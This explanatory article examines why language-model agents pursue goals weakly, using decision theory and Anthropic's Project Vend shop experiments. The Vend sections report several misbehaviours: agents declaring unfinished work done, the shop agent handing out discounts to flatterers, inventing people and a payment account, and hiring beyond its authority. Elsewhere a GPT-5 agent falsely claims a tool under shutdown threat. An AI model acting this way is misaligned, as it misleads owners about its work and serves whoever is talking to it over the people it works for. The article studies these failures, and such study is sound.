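# Evidence of bounded, accommodating or lax goal pursuit by language-model agents

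## Maximizers, satisficers and language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) that acts in repeated steps through tools such as email, web search or a code editor. A user gives the agent a goal in ordinary words, such as repairing a program or running a small shop at a profit, and the agent works out how to achieve it. In 2025 and 2026, companies and researchers let such agents run for hours or days at a time, sometimes longer, and published what happened. The agents often pursued their goals weakly. They stopped before the work was finished, reported unfinished work as done, or gave in to whoever was talking to them.

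When agents stop early, it matters to anyone who pays for their work. It also bears on an older question in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of the field's early theory assumes that a capable AI will be a maximizer, meaning that it treats its goal as a quantity and pushes it as high as possible, regardless of the harm to anything else. Such an AI is dangerous because it never lets up, so agents that stop early are at least a puzzle for this view. Whether they are evidence against it depends on why they stop, and working that out requires a few ideas from decision theory and some knowledge of how the agents work.

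### Maximizers

A maximizer is an agent that picks whichever available action it expects to score highest on its goal, with no level that counts as enough. The word "expects" stands for a calculation. For each action the agent lists the outcomes that might follow, gives each outcome a value, multiplies that value by the outcome's probability, and adds up the products. In symbols, if P(s | a) is the probability of outcome s after action a, and V(s) is the value of that outcome, the agent chooses the action a with the largest

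Σ P(s | a) × V(s), summed over all outcomes s.

This rule became important in AI safety because of the claim that a sufficiently able maximizer will seek things like survival, money and power, even though the rule includes none of them.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, made the case with a robot that cares only about playing chess. If someone switches the robot off, it plays no more games, so any plan that ends that way scores very low by the robot's own standard. As an invented example, suppose the robot would play 1,000 more games if left on, but sees a one-in-ten chance that its owner will unplug it before the first. That risk lowers its expected total by 100 games. If disabling the plug takes as long as playing one game, the robot gains about 99 games by doing so. The robot also has reason to protect its goal, since it would play less chess if someone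 reprogrammed it to prefer checkers, and to acquire space, energy and matter, which help with almost any project. It would have these reasons even if nobody built in greed or a fear of death. Omohundro complained in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that a nine-year-old nephew could follow the argument about the off switch while "very smart people" kept disputing it.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) called the general version instrumental convergence. Certain intermediate goals raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals, and many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, reasoning better, having better technology, and acquiring resources.

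The thesis holds only under certain conditions. The argument for self-preservation requires a goal that extends some way into the future. The argument for acquiring resources depends on how hard they are to get, and Bostrom grants that an agent with no easy way to get them may often find it not worth trying. An agent with an email account and a few hundred dollars is much closer to that case than to the superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) that Bostrom mainly has in mind. If such an agent doesn't amass resources, the reason may only be that doing so wasn't worth the effort.

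The best-known example of a maximizer is an AI that makes paperclips. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) describes a version in which a superintelligence has the sole goal of manufacturing "as many paperclips as possible". It resists any attempt to change that goal, and it turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The example depends heavily on the phrase "as many as possible". Each further paperclip adds to the score, however many exist already, so the superintelligence always has a reason to make more. If the goal were to make 32 paperclips, it would no longer have that reason to convert the planet once it had made 32.

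### Satisficers and bounded goals

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon questioned whether anybody chooses by the maximizer's rule. The rule requires a definite value for every outcome and, in its usual form, a probability, and Simon saw no evidence that people perform such calculations in situations of any complexity. In chess, for example, he roughly estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves from the middle of a game, eight by each player, allows about 10²⁴ legal variations. A player who settles for any line leading to a clearly won position can find one by examining fewer than a hundred.

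An agent that chooses like this chess player is a satisficer: it accepts the first option it finds that meets a set threshold. In Simon's example, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable, so offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory. A rational seller with both offers at once would take the $25,000. But offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. He would need nearly complete information about future offers to work out the best threshold. Without it, he can start with a high price and adjust it as he sees what people offer. According to Econlib's encyclopedia entry *Herbert Alexander Simon*, Simon saw companies in much the same way, as making satisfactory decisions rather than the profit-maximizing ones assumed in textbook economics.

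In Simon's account, the threshold, or "aspiration level", rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. A searcher who keeps failing can settle for less or look further afield, and Simon calls an organism more persistent the more it relies on looking further. So an agent that gives up may have had a low threshold from the start, or it may have started with a high one and lowered it when the work got difficult.

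Satisficing is a way of choosing that accepts an option once it is good enough, while a bounded goal is one that an agent can fully meet, after which more effort gains nothing. The two often go together. Simon's simplest model has both, since every outcome is worth either 1 (satisfactory) or 0 (unsatisfactory). But a maximizer can also have a bounded goal, and Bostrom points out in a footnote that it might still not stop. A maximizer whose goal is to make 32 paperclips can make them and then count them again in case it made a mistake. A second count might raise its confidence from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, and a third would add a little more. The gains shrink fast but never quite reach zero, so if counting carries no penalty and no other action scores higher, the agent will keep counting and acquiring resources to count with. A bounded goal therefore removes the need for endless paperclips but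 doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop. A small penalty for each count would stop it, as would a rule that accepts a "good enough" result.

### A shopkeeper with three prices

An invented example compares the types. A shopkeeper buys mugs for $4 each and can sell them at $6, $8 or $10. She knows from experience roughly how much each price brings in per week.

| Price | Mugs sold in a week | Weekly profit |
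|---|---|---|
| $6 | 50 | $100 |
| $8 | 40 | $160 |
| $10 | 30 or 10, equally likely | $180 or $60, on average $120 |

If the shopkeeper is a maximizer whose goal is profit, she charges $8. The $10 price could bring in more in a lucky week, but its expected profit is only $120. If she is a satisficer with a threshold of $100 and happens to consider the lowest price first, she charges $6 and stops looking. She never learns that she is passing up $60 a week, and her rule would give her no reason to change the price if she did.

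A maximizer can also have a bounded goal. If the shopkeeper owes $100 in rent at the end of the week and has no use for money beyond that, she is indifferent between prices of $6 and $8, because both are certain to cover the rent. She avoids $10, which covers it only half the time.

Accommodation means giving up part of the stated goal to please or agree with another party. An accommodating shopkeeper wants profit, knows she would earn the most at $8, and writes $8 on the tag. When a customer calls the price unfair, she sells him a mug for $6. The next customer has heard about it and asks for the same price, and soon everyone pays $6. Her profit for the week is $100, the same as the satisficer's.

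Because the totals match, an observer cannot tell from the accounts alone which kind of shopkeeper runs the shop, but changing the circumstances can reveal it. If the profit target rises to $150, the satisficer moves on to a price of $8, while the accommodating shopkeeper starts at $8 as before and lowers the price as soon as people complain. A customer might also ask to buy a mug for $4, the price the shop paid. The satisficer will refuse if such sales would take her profit below $100, while the accommodating shopkeeper may well agree. A maximizer will also sell a mug for $6 to someone who would otherwise leave, provided other customers don't find out, because $2 of profit is better than none. Not every discount is therefore a sign of accommodation.

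### Building and training an agent

A language-model agent's goal, memory and judgment are spread over several parts. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a September 2025 guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop". The model itself only takes in text, and in many cases images, and produces text. The scaffold is the software, prompts and tools around the model that let it work as an agent. Engineers also call the software part a harness.

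On each turn of the loop, the scaffold sends the model its instructions, a description of the available tools, and a record of everything so far. The model writes a reply, which may include a request to use a tool, for example to send an email or run a program. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the record, and sends everything back to the model. In a simple scaffold, the loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool, so stopping takes no special decision, only a closing message instead of another request.

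The record cannot grow forever, because a model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time. This limit, the context window, is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). According to Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5*, that model, released in June 2026, has a window of a million tokens. Long tasks can exceed even that, and before the window is full, models recall its contents less accurately as text accumulates, which Anthropic describes as "context rot". The usual remedy is compaction, in which the scaffold replaces the agent's earlier history with a summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the model writes this summary, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs and dropping old tool results. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently.

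Compaction can lose details, and Anthropic warns that their importance may become clear only later. *Scaling Managed Agents*, a 2026 Anthropic engineering post, makes the same point about any irreversible choice of what to keep, and describes a design that stores the full log outside the context window so that the agent can reread it. This matters for goal pursuit because a language-model agent's goal is usually a few sentences in the context window, next to emails, error messages and customer messages, rather than part of its machinery like the goal of Omohundro's chess robot. The agent can lose track of those sentences as it can of any others.

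How a model responds to those sentences depends on its training, which has several stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, and so picks up how people write about their work, including how they finish it. Developers then train the model to be an assistant. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. Anthropic reports in its July 2026 description of Claude Opus 5 that paid workers do this sort of "preference selection". Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks. For example, the model attempts a programming problem, an automatic check scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score.

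Each stage could plausibly encourage weak pursuit. Human raters may favor answers that agree with them. An automatic check rewards whatever passes it, so a loose check may reward a half-finished program with a confident report. These are possible causes, and only evidence from actual agents can show whether any of them applies in a given case. Developers also influence effort directly, since some models have an adjustable "effort" setting (the default for Claude Fable 5 is "high").

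### Three forms of weak pursuit

Weak pursuit means doing less for the stated goal than the agent's abilities and permissions allow. It comes in three main forms.

The simplest form of lax goal pursuit is stopping early. When Anthropic engineers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to build software, the model began to wrap up its work as it neared what it took to be the limit of its context window. They called this "context anxiety". Compaction did not stop it, so they had the scaffold clear the window and start a fresh agent with a written handover. Anthropic reports that the behavior was gone when they ran the same scaffold with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that the older model was the source. One model's habits may therefore not hold for agents in general. By November 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a much stronger model, advertised engineering work that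 runs for days and involves hundreds of subagents (helper agents that the main agent directs).

A premature completion claim is a report that a task is finished when required parts are not done. An agent that does half the work and accurately reports having done half has stopped early, but it has not made a premature completion claim. Cheesecake Labs' *Harness Engineering* recounts that in November 2025 Justin Young of Anthropic described Claude looking over a partly built project, seeing progress, and declaring the job done. Agents that check work can make the same mistake. When Anthropic had Claude test software built by another Claude agent, early versions of the tester found real faults, persuaded themselves that the faults were minor, and approved the work.

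Accommodation, the third form, requires another party, such as a customer, a user, a colleague or a second agent. The agent may work hard and report honestly but still concede to that party what it was supposed to secure. One episode can combine all of these forms. For example, an agent might drop a difficult requirement and tell the user that everything is finished because the user seemed impatient.

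### Telling weak pursuit from other failures

An agent that gets a poor result may be pursuing its goal weakly, or the task may be beyond its abilities. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Tom Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) criticizes earlier AI research for often conflating the two. It defines goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities towards a given goal, and measures this by comparing the model's performance with what it would have achieved by using its abilities fully. Few of the documented cases include such careful measurements, but three simpler questions with the same aim can be asked about all of them.

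The best evidence that an agent could have done better is the same model succeeding at the same task in other conditions. Without such evidence, a poor result may reflect a lack of ability rather than lax pursuit of the goal, just as a shopkeeper who cannot multiply will misprice her mugs however much she cares about profit.

How to interpret an agent's behavior depends partly on what the agent had reason to know. A shopkeeper who has never charged $8 has no sales figures for that price. For a language-model agent, what matters is what was in its context window at the time. If compaction had removed an instruction, the agent's failure to follow it is weak evidence of how it pursues goals, unless it could easily have looked the instruction up.

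Stopping short counts as weak goal pursuit only if more effort was allowed and would have taken few extra resources. Owners set budgets, deadlines and rules, and an agent that keeps to them is doing its job. Everitt and colleagues make the related point that less than full goal-directedness can be a good thing, because it is good to make money but not by fraud. An agent that is about to run out of context does well to wrap up, so Sonnet 4.5's habit of wrapping up early counts as weak pursuit only where it still had room to work.

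The questions can have different answers, as an experiment described by Anthropic shows. An engineer asked for a program for making simple video games. A single agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 produced one that looked right, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls. The same model was able to produce a program whose games could be played when it ran in a scaffold with one agent to plan, one to build and one to test. But the second run cost more than twenty times as much as the first, so not all of the difference between the programs can be counted as weak pursuit by the single agent. A narrower criticism is easier to defend. Starting one game and pressing a key would have exposed the fault, so if the agent had the means to do that, it handed over the program without making a very easy check.

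## Project Vend: Claude runs an office shop

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic had one of its Claude models run a shop in its San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. It sold goods to Anthropic's employees for real money, which makes it the closest real counterpart to the invented mug shop. Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, built the equipment and software, and its staff did the physical work, such as restocking. The agent was called Claudius to distinguish it from ordinary uses of Claude.

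The first phase lasted about a month, from March 13 to April 17 according to the business magazine Inc., and the agent, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money. In the second phase, which Anthropic described that December, the agent ran on Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, with better tools and an AI manager, and by the autumn it was making a steady profit. In both phases, customers talked it into deals that a sensible shopkeeper would have refused.

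### The instruction and the tools

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a June 2025 report on the first phase, reproduces much of the instructions that gave Claudius its goal. They told Claudius that it owned a vending machine and that its task was to "generate profits from it by stocking it with popular products" from wholesalers. They also warned, "You go bankrupt if your money balance goes below $0." The instructions gave a starting balance, advised against orders much larger than the machine could hold, and explained that people at Andon Labs would do physical work for an hourly fee.

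The instruction is to make a profit, but it doesn't specify how much. An agent could reasonably take it to mean earning as much as possible, or just finishing with more money than it started with. An agent that loses money fails under either reading, but passing up an extra sale is a failure only under the first.

Claudius could search the web, email Andon's staff and wholesalers, keep notes, talk to customers on the workplace messaging app Slack, and change the prices at the checkout. The emails never left the experiment, and Andon's staff played the wholesalers without the agent's knowledge. The agent needed the notes because the shop's full history would not fit in the model's context window, so it could lose track of anything it didn't write down. People also reviewed large purchases, but not strictly. Andon's founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, said in an August 2025 podcast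 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, that they would block a $6,000 titanium cube but otherwise let the agent buy what it chose.

The founders adapted the software in about three days from their own simulated vending benchmark. They expected the agent to run a quiet snack business, studying which snacks sold well and trying new ones. As they recalled in Latent Space's *Reality*, a June 2026 podcast interview, customers instead used Slack to order whatever odd things they could think of. One employee asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and soon many others wanted one.

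Claudius did some of this work well. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. After another employee suggested taking advance orders for unusual items, Claudius announced a "Custom Concierge" service to do so. It also turned down orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. These successes give some idea of what Sonnet 3.7 could do in this job, and so of which failures can't be explained by a lack of ability.

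### Missed sales and metal cubes

One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that Americans can buy online for $15. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind for future inventory decisions, and did not pursue the sale. This looks like weak pursuit on each of the three questions. The model had found Chocomel without difficulty, so it could very probably have found Irn-Bru. It knew about the offer and could have looked up the price with one search. Nothing in its instructions discouraged such an order, and an $85 markup leaves plenty to cover Andon's labor. The customer may have been joking, as Anthropic's employees often were, but the agent could have found out by asking for the money first.

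Claudius was also slow to change its prices. During the month, it raised only one price because of high demand, moving Sumo Citrus (a large, sweet mandarin) from $2.50 to $2.95. It evidently could have done this again, and each change took one tool call. How much money it missed depends on how many other items would have sold at higher prices, so this is weaker evidence than the Irn-Bru case. Claudius also sold Coke Zero for $3.00 a can next to a staff refrigerator that held the same drink for free. A customer explained the problem, but Claudius carried on as before, although it then had the relevant information and could easily have replaced the cans with something else.

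The shop's value fell most steeply after Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes and sold them at a loss. Anthropic reports that the agent quoted prices for the cubes without doing any research. The New Yorker journalist Lewis-Kraus writes in *What Is Claude?* that an accidental fire sale of cubes reduced the shop's net worth by 17 percent on a single day in April. Gadget Review's *Claude AI Tried Running a Shop and Failed Spectacularly* reports that the shop started with $1,000 and was worth less than $800 at the end.

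A shopkeeper who is trying hard to make money can still sell below cost if she doesn't know what her goods cost, so selling below cost doesn't by itself show indifference to profit. In the first phase, Claudius did not always have the purchase price of its stock in view, a problem Anthropic later fixed. Some of the loss on the tungsten cubes therefore came from missing information. Claudius was still partly at fault, because it could have searched for the price of tungsten with little effort before quoting a price.

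Other bad purchases suggest a lack of ability. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution about an agent in one of the real shops that tried to buy five items at around $500 each when it had only about $1,600. The purchase failed, and the agent then bought three of them, which left it with roughly $100. Backlund attributed this to the models having little notion of saving money for later. An agent like that might run out of cash even if it were fully committed to profit.

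### Discounts that came back

Customers soon discovered they could get lower prices by asking. Claudius handed out discount codes on Slack and let other people use them to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. In an Anthropic video, transcribed in Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business*, an employee describes persuading the agent that he was the company's "preeminent legal influencer". Claudius created a code that gave his followers ten percent off, and when somebody used it on an expensive purchase, Claudius gave the employee a free tungsten cube as a reward. Colleagues then claimed to be influencers too. Lewis-Kraus reports that the agent also accepted codes employees had made up, including one for 100 percent off.

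The staff discount provides the best evidence that Claudius tended to give way. Claudius was offering 25 percent off to Anthropic employees when one of them pointed out that they made up "99% of your customers", so the discount was a price cut for nearly everyone. Claudius's reply began, "You make an excellent point!" After some more discussion, it announced a plan to simplify its prices and eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

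Claudius evidently understood the argument, since it responded with a sensible plan. The effort of refusing doesn't explain the reversal either, because a refusal takes one short message. Claudius may have lost track of the plan. Anthropic lists learning and memory among the agent's substantial difficulties in this phase, and does not say whether the plan was in its notes when it resumed the discounts. If the notes did include the plan, Claudius abandoned its own policy as soon as customers pressed it. Without the plan, each request may have looked like a new one, but Claudius still had its instruction to make a profit, which the scaffold sends on every turn, and it tended to agree to discounts anyway.

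Some of the discounts followed lies. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's testing team, recounts that a team member got $200 out of the agent by saying that it had already promised a discount. If Claudius believed this, it was deceived and wasn't giving up profit to please anyone. Claudius was easy to fool even when no money was at stake. During a vote that it organized on Slack, an employee claimed that Apple's chief executive had told him how all 164,000 Apple employees wanted to vote, and the agent added 164,000 votes to the count.

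A customer who said that they were poor and had lost their food stamps asked for a free bag of chips, and Claudius gave them one. It makes little difference whether Claudius believed the story, because a customer's poverty gives the shop a reason to be kind but no way to make a profit. The gift therefore fits the definition of accommodation and is easier to interpret than many of the other discounts, which could be accommodation, credulity or both.

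Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that Claudius usually resisted tricks that took one or two messages, such as a story about a kidnapped grandmother, but seemed to believe a story every time someone built it up over ten or more messages. Its resistance may have worn down under repeated requests, or a detailed false story may be harder to detect than a crude one.

### An invented bank account and an invented body

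For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to a nonexistent account on Venmo, a payment app. This was a hallucination, the term researchers use when a model presents false details as fact. The error worked against the shop's profit, but it didn't please anyone or help Claudius win an argument, so it probably reflects a lack of ability rather than what the agent was pursuing.

On March 31, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with an Andon employee named Sarah, who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another supplier and said it had signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails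 to Anthropic's security staff. Eventually it noticed that the date was April 1. It recorded in its notes a meeting with security that never took place, told customers that somebody had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fools' joke, and resumed selling snacks.

Anthropic does not know what caused this episode. It is poor evidence about how strongly the agent pursued profit, but it shows how unreliable the agent's memory could be. Claudius's notes were supposed to preserve information that did not fit in its context window, and they now included an imaginary meeting. Anyone judging what Claudius knew at a given moment has to allow for false records as well as missing ones.

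### Checks before quoting a price

Anthropic's December 2025 report on the second phase of *Project Vend* describes a much better equipped shop. Claudius now had customer management software to track buyers, suppliers and orders. Its inventory system always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. It could use a web browser to compare suppliers and delivery times, set itself reminders, and create payment links to collect money before ordering. People still approved its purchases. Anthropic did not train a model specially for shopkeeping or add new defenses against manipulation.

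The business, which the agent named "Vendings and Stuff", opened a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Andon also split Claudius into several parallel branches that shared some memory. According to Latent Space, a single agent had been jumping between as many as ten Slack conversations about different orders, which led to poor customer service. A separate agent named Clothius took over custom T-shirts, hats and other branded goods.

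Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was prompting Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a product request. In the first phase, it had tended to answer immediately with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. After the change, prices went up and waiting times got longer, but the figures were more realistic. Anthropic wrote that it had "rediscovered that bureaucracy matters", because checklists act as an institutional memory that prevents common mistakes.

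The procedure changes what the agent knows when it makes a decision. If Claudius has just looked up a cube and found that it costs $60, that figure is in its context window when it writes the price. Telling it to care more about profit would not have put the figure there. The improvement therefore fits the view that Claudius priced items below cost largely because it lacked information and skipped checks. If it had been underpricing purely out of generosity, it could have continued after seeing the cost.

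The shop's results did improve. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes Anthropic's chart of weekly results, which shows heavy losses in April and May 2025 and consistent profits from October. Branded stress balls, the most popular custom product, earned a margin of over 40 percent. Hats bearing the shop's name sold at a loss of about 50 percent, and Anthropic isn't sure why. Some kinds of tungsten cube even became profitable, which was much easier after Andon bought a laser machine to engrave them itself.

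It is impossible to tell from these figures which changes worked. Within a few months, Anthropic replaced the model, rewrote the prompts, added tools and procedures, and opened new locations, and it kept no unchanged shop for comparison. It also says the phases were not clearly separated, because engineers kept adjusting the system throughout. Anthropic reports that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have improved the shop's finances even if the agent had not changed. Anthropic did not test its view that the new procedure was among the most effective changes in an experiment, but it is the informed judgment of people who watched the shop every day.

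### An AI manager

The other main change was the addition of a second agent, Seymour Cash, as Claudius's chief executive. Petersson told Latent Space that Claudius had not been prioritizing the shop's finances, so Andon wrote the new agent's prompt to be "super capitalistic" and always put profit first. Cash could set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report to it in a Slack channel. In one message, Cash announced that it had to approve all financial decisions and that every price needed a margin of at least 50 percent.

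The same message included a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter. A shop can raise its revenue by selling more goods at a loss, so the target was a poor guide to profit without the rule on margins. Cash also slightly miscalculated how far the shop was from the target. With sales so far of $2,649.20, it put the gap at $12,287.25, about $64 too low.

After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Anthropic notes that both meant giving up the revenue entirely. Cash refused more than 100 requests from Claudius to treat a customer leniently, and approved about eight times as many.

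Whether the shop gained from the exchange depends on how many discounts and refunds it had been giving before, but Anthropic reports the changes only as proportions. An invented example could compare a shop that starts with few refunds to one that starts with more, with a typical discount costing the shop $2 and a typical refund $20.

| | Discounts before and after | Refunds before and after | Total cost before and after |
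|---|---|---|---|
| Few refunds at first | 100, then 20 | 2, then 6 | $240, then $160 |
| More refunds at first | 100, then 20 | 10, then 30 | $400, then $640 |

Both shops cut their discounts by 80 percent and tripled their refunds, but the first saved $80 while the second lost $240. Sales growth would make the comparison even harder, because a shop with more customers will make more refunds. Anthropic itself suggests the business may have started making money despite its chief executive.

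Cash's record is fairly strong evidence that it was able to refuse requests. It had refused a hundred of them, refusing took a single message, and both its prompt and its own messages called for protecting the margins. But the approval rate doesn't show how many of the requests deserved approval. Shops have good reason to refund an order that never arrives, and Claudius had a history of promising unrealistic delivery dates. A rate of 89 percent would be unremarkable if most of the requests came from customers with a genuine complaint.

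Backlund's account suggests that many did not get such careful treatment. In his telling, Cash began as a tough manager who watched the margins. Claudius would reply that a customer was in a difficult situation and should get a discount, and Cash would agree to make an exception. After enough messages, the two agents held the same view. Left alone at night, they sometimes stopped discussing business, and Anthropic's staff would wake up to find that the agents had been exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours.

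Anthropic thinks Cash failed as a manager largely because it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and so shared many of its weaknesses. If a customer's story won Claudius's sympathy, it was likely to win Cash's too when Claudius passed it on. This also helps explain why procedures worked better than pressure. An agent told to look up the cost before quoting a price knows what to do next, and anybody can check whether it did so, whereas an agent told to protect margins still has to decide case by case whether to make an exception for a customer. Clothius was a more successful colleague, partly, Anthropic thinks, because it had a separate job and left Claudius to concentrate on food and drinks.

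### Onions, guards and an election

Claudius and Cash remained easy to exploit. An engineer asked whether the shop would agree now to a price for a large quantity of onions in January, and Cash called the idea "Brilliant!" It had found wholesale prices of $0.50 to $0.80 a pound, and proposed to fix the price of 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The shop would pay the engineer the difference if onions cost more than that in January, and the engineer would pay the shop if they cost less. Cash called it off after another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts.

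Few shopkeepers have heard of that law, so missing it is weak evidence about the agents' commitment to profit. The contract's terms are better evidence. At $0.80 a pound the shop would owe $60, and at $0.50 it would receive $60. Since $0.65 was the middle of the range, the shop could expect to gain nothing on average, and it charged no fee for taking the risk. The manager had insisted on margins of 50 percent, yet it was enthusiastic about a deal with an expected margin of zero. It may not have understood the contract, or it may have gone along with a customer's clever idea, and we can't tell which from a single exchange.

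When an employee reported that people were taking items without paying, Claudius proposed to message the unknown thieves and demand the money. It then tried to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. The agent did too much here, and it failed because of poor judgment rather than lack of effort.

Claudius gave in more easily in the election for the chief executive's name. One employee, Mihir, suggested "Big Dawg", and another claimed without evidence that their whole part of the company had voted for it. Claudius accepted the votes. After someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir himself was now the chief executive, and the people running the project had to step in and give the job to Cash. Other employees tried to buy gold bars from the shop for less than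 the market price.

Anthropic's staff are unusual customers, since many of them test AI systems for a living and enjoyed finding the shop's weaknesses. Backlund argued on The Cognitive Revolution that people will try to mess with any agent they can chat with. Petersson answered that if the public used a machine without knowing that an AI ran it, the simulated shop would be a better guide to the results than the office shop. Both could be right, because chatting with the agent gives customers a way to persuade it. The first phase was also a single run of one model at one site. Evidence from other customers came later, when Anthropic let reporters in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom test the shop and Andon placed machines with other companies.

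### The helpfulness explanation

Anthropic offered the same explanation for the agent's generosity in both phases. In June it speculated that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests immediately. In December it wrote that the models made business decisions less from market principles than from the perspective of "a friend who just wants to be nice".

The explanation has a plausible mechanism. A chatbot is normally supposed to serve the person typing, so training that rewards helpful answers also rewards giving that person what they ask for. In a shop, the person typing is a customer who wants to pay less, while the goal comes from the owner, who wants the customer to pay more. A model that keeps its usual habit will serve the customer instead of the owner. Petersson said on Latent Space that Andon had wanted an entrepreneur, who might agree to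 stock an unusual item once five other people had asked for it, but got an assistant that went and found the item.

Several observations support this. Claudius's mistakes over discounts nearly all favored whoever was talking to it, whereas a shopkeeper who was merely incompetent would sometimes err in the shop's favor. Sonnet 3.7's successors had the same habit, as did a manager whose prompt told it to put profit first. Anthropic also reports that better prompts reduced the unwise discounts, which suggests that the newer models could hold their prices but often didn't until someone gave them firmer instructions.

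But helpfulness does not explain everything that went wrong. It explains the discounts and gifts much better than the missed sales, which look more like a failure to notice opportunities or act on them. A helpful shopkeeper would have ordered the Irn-Bru for a customer who was willing to pay more than six times the usual price, and would not have kept charging $3 for a drink that was free next door. One employee complained of paying $15 for 120 grams of Swedish Fish, a chewy candy, according to CBS News. Claudius was not accommodating either when it threatened to replace Andon's staff.

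Nobody has tested the explanation directly. A direct test would compare two versions of a model that differed only in their training for helpfulness, each running an identical shop for similar customers. Without that comparison, credulity could also explain many of the discounts. The instruction to make profits from "popular products" may also have played some part, since generous prices are one way to make products popular.

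The behavior has changed with newer models. By June 2026 the shop was running on the latest version of Sonnet, and Backlund told Latent Space that Claudius had become better at not quoting prices that were too low. It had less need of a strict manager, so Cash had moved on to new projects, such as selling mystery boxes. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Petersson says that the shop was doing so well after six months that it became "a bit boring", and that he now doubts whether humans could do much better. Petersson's company builds these shops, and he gave no figures. But if he is right, the softness that customers exploited in 2025 came from particular models and the way Anthropic and Andon had set them up, and an agent can lose much of it without anyone changing its goal.

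## AI-run shops outside Anthropic's offices

Claudius always ran on a Claude model, and its customers at Anthropic enjoyed tricking it. Andon Labs also ran machines in other offices, some with other companies' models, and in 2026 it opened a store and a café where anyone can walk in. Agents in these businesses kept favoring whoever was talking to them. But most of the store's and the café's losses seem to have come from bad orders, high running costs and a shortage of customers.

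### Seven machines, six models

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (August 2025) describes seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and firms close to the field. More than 500 people had used them, total sales had passed $14,000, and Andon had tried six language models. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, although Andon's staff regularly stepped in to help. The agents handled small tasks well but planned badly over longer periods.

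Andon calls all of its agents "very sycophantic", meaning they flatter people and go along with them too readily. They gave discounts even when explicitly instructed not to. An agent with that instruction can't justify a discount as a way to win customers and make a profit. Another agent created a board of directors for itself and appointed a trusted customer as chairman.

OpenAI's models did this too. When Petersson asked who made sure that prices were fair, an agent running on the small model gpt-oss-20b described a pricing team and then supplied four names. It had written in its reasoning that it should not fabricate real names, and then chose generic ones. Another agent, running on GPT-5, described a tool that filled Amazon shopping carts. It had no such tool, but kept claiming it did when Backlund threatened to shut it down. Andon says nearly all the deception it found involved inventing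 something to please a customer. That fits the GPT-5 case poorly, because Backlund plainly wanted the truth.

These machines provide better evidence about how other models behave than about how agents deal with other kinds of customers, because people at most sites tried to fool the agents several times a day, as they had at Anthropic. The evidence may also overlap with Project Vend, since some of the examples involve a business called Vendings and Stuff, which is the name of Anthropic's shop.

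### Happy Hour

The most expensive example came from an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4. To increase sales, it had announced a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1. A customer whom Andon calls Mark saw nothing he wanted and asked to buy credit for later, and the agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. A second customer, "Ben", then offered $1,000 for 1,000 of these credits. The agent took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been harmless, but Ben told it to do the math correctly. It agreed at once:

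1,000 credits × $50 = $50,000 of credit, for a payment of $1,000.

Moments later, the agent let Ben pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. After that and $13 of other orders, he had $48,987 in credit left. Andon counts this as a loss of about $49,000, though the shop would lose that much only if the goods Ben bought with the credit cost the shop that much. Another customer asked for a Tesla Cybertruck, and the agent added one to his order for $1.

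Someone eventually asked whether Happy Hour made financial sense. The agent then sent Andon an urgent message listing costs of about $493,345 and revenue of $40, and canceled the orders.

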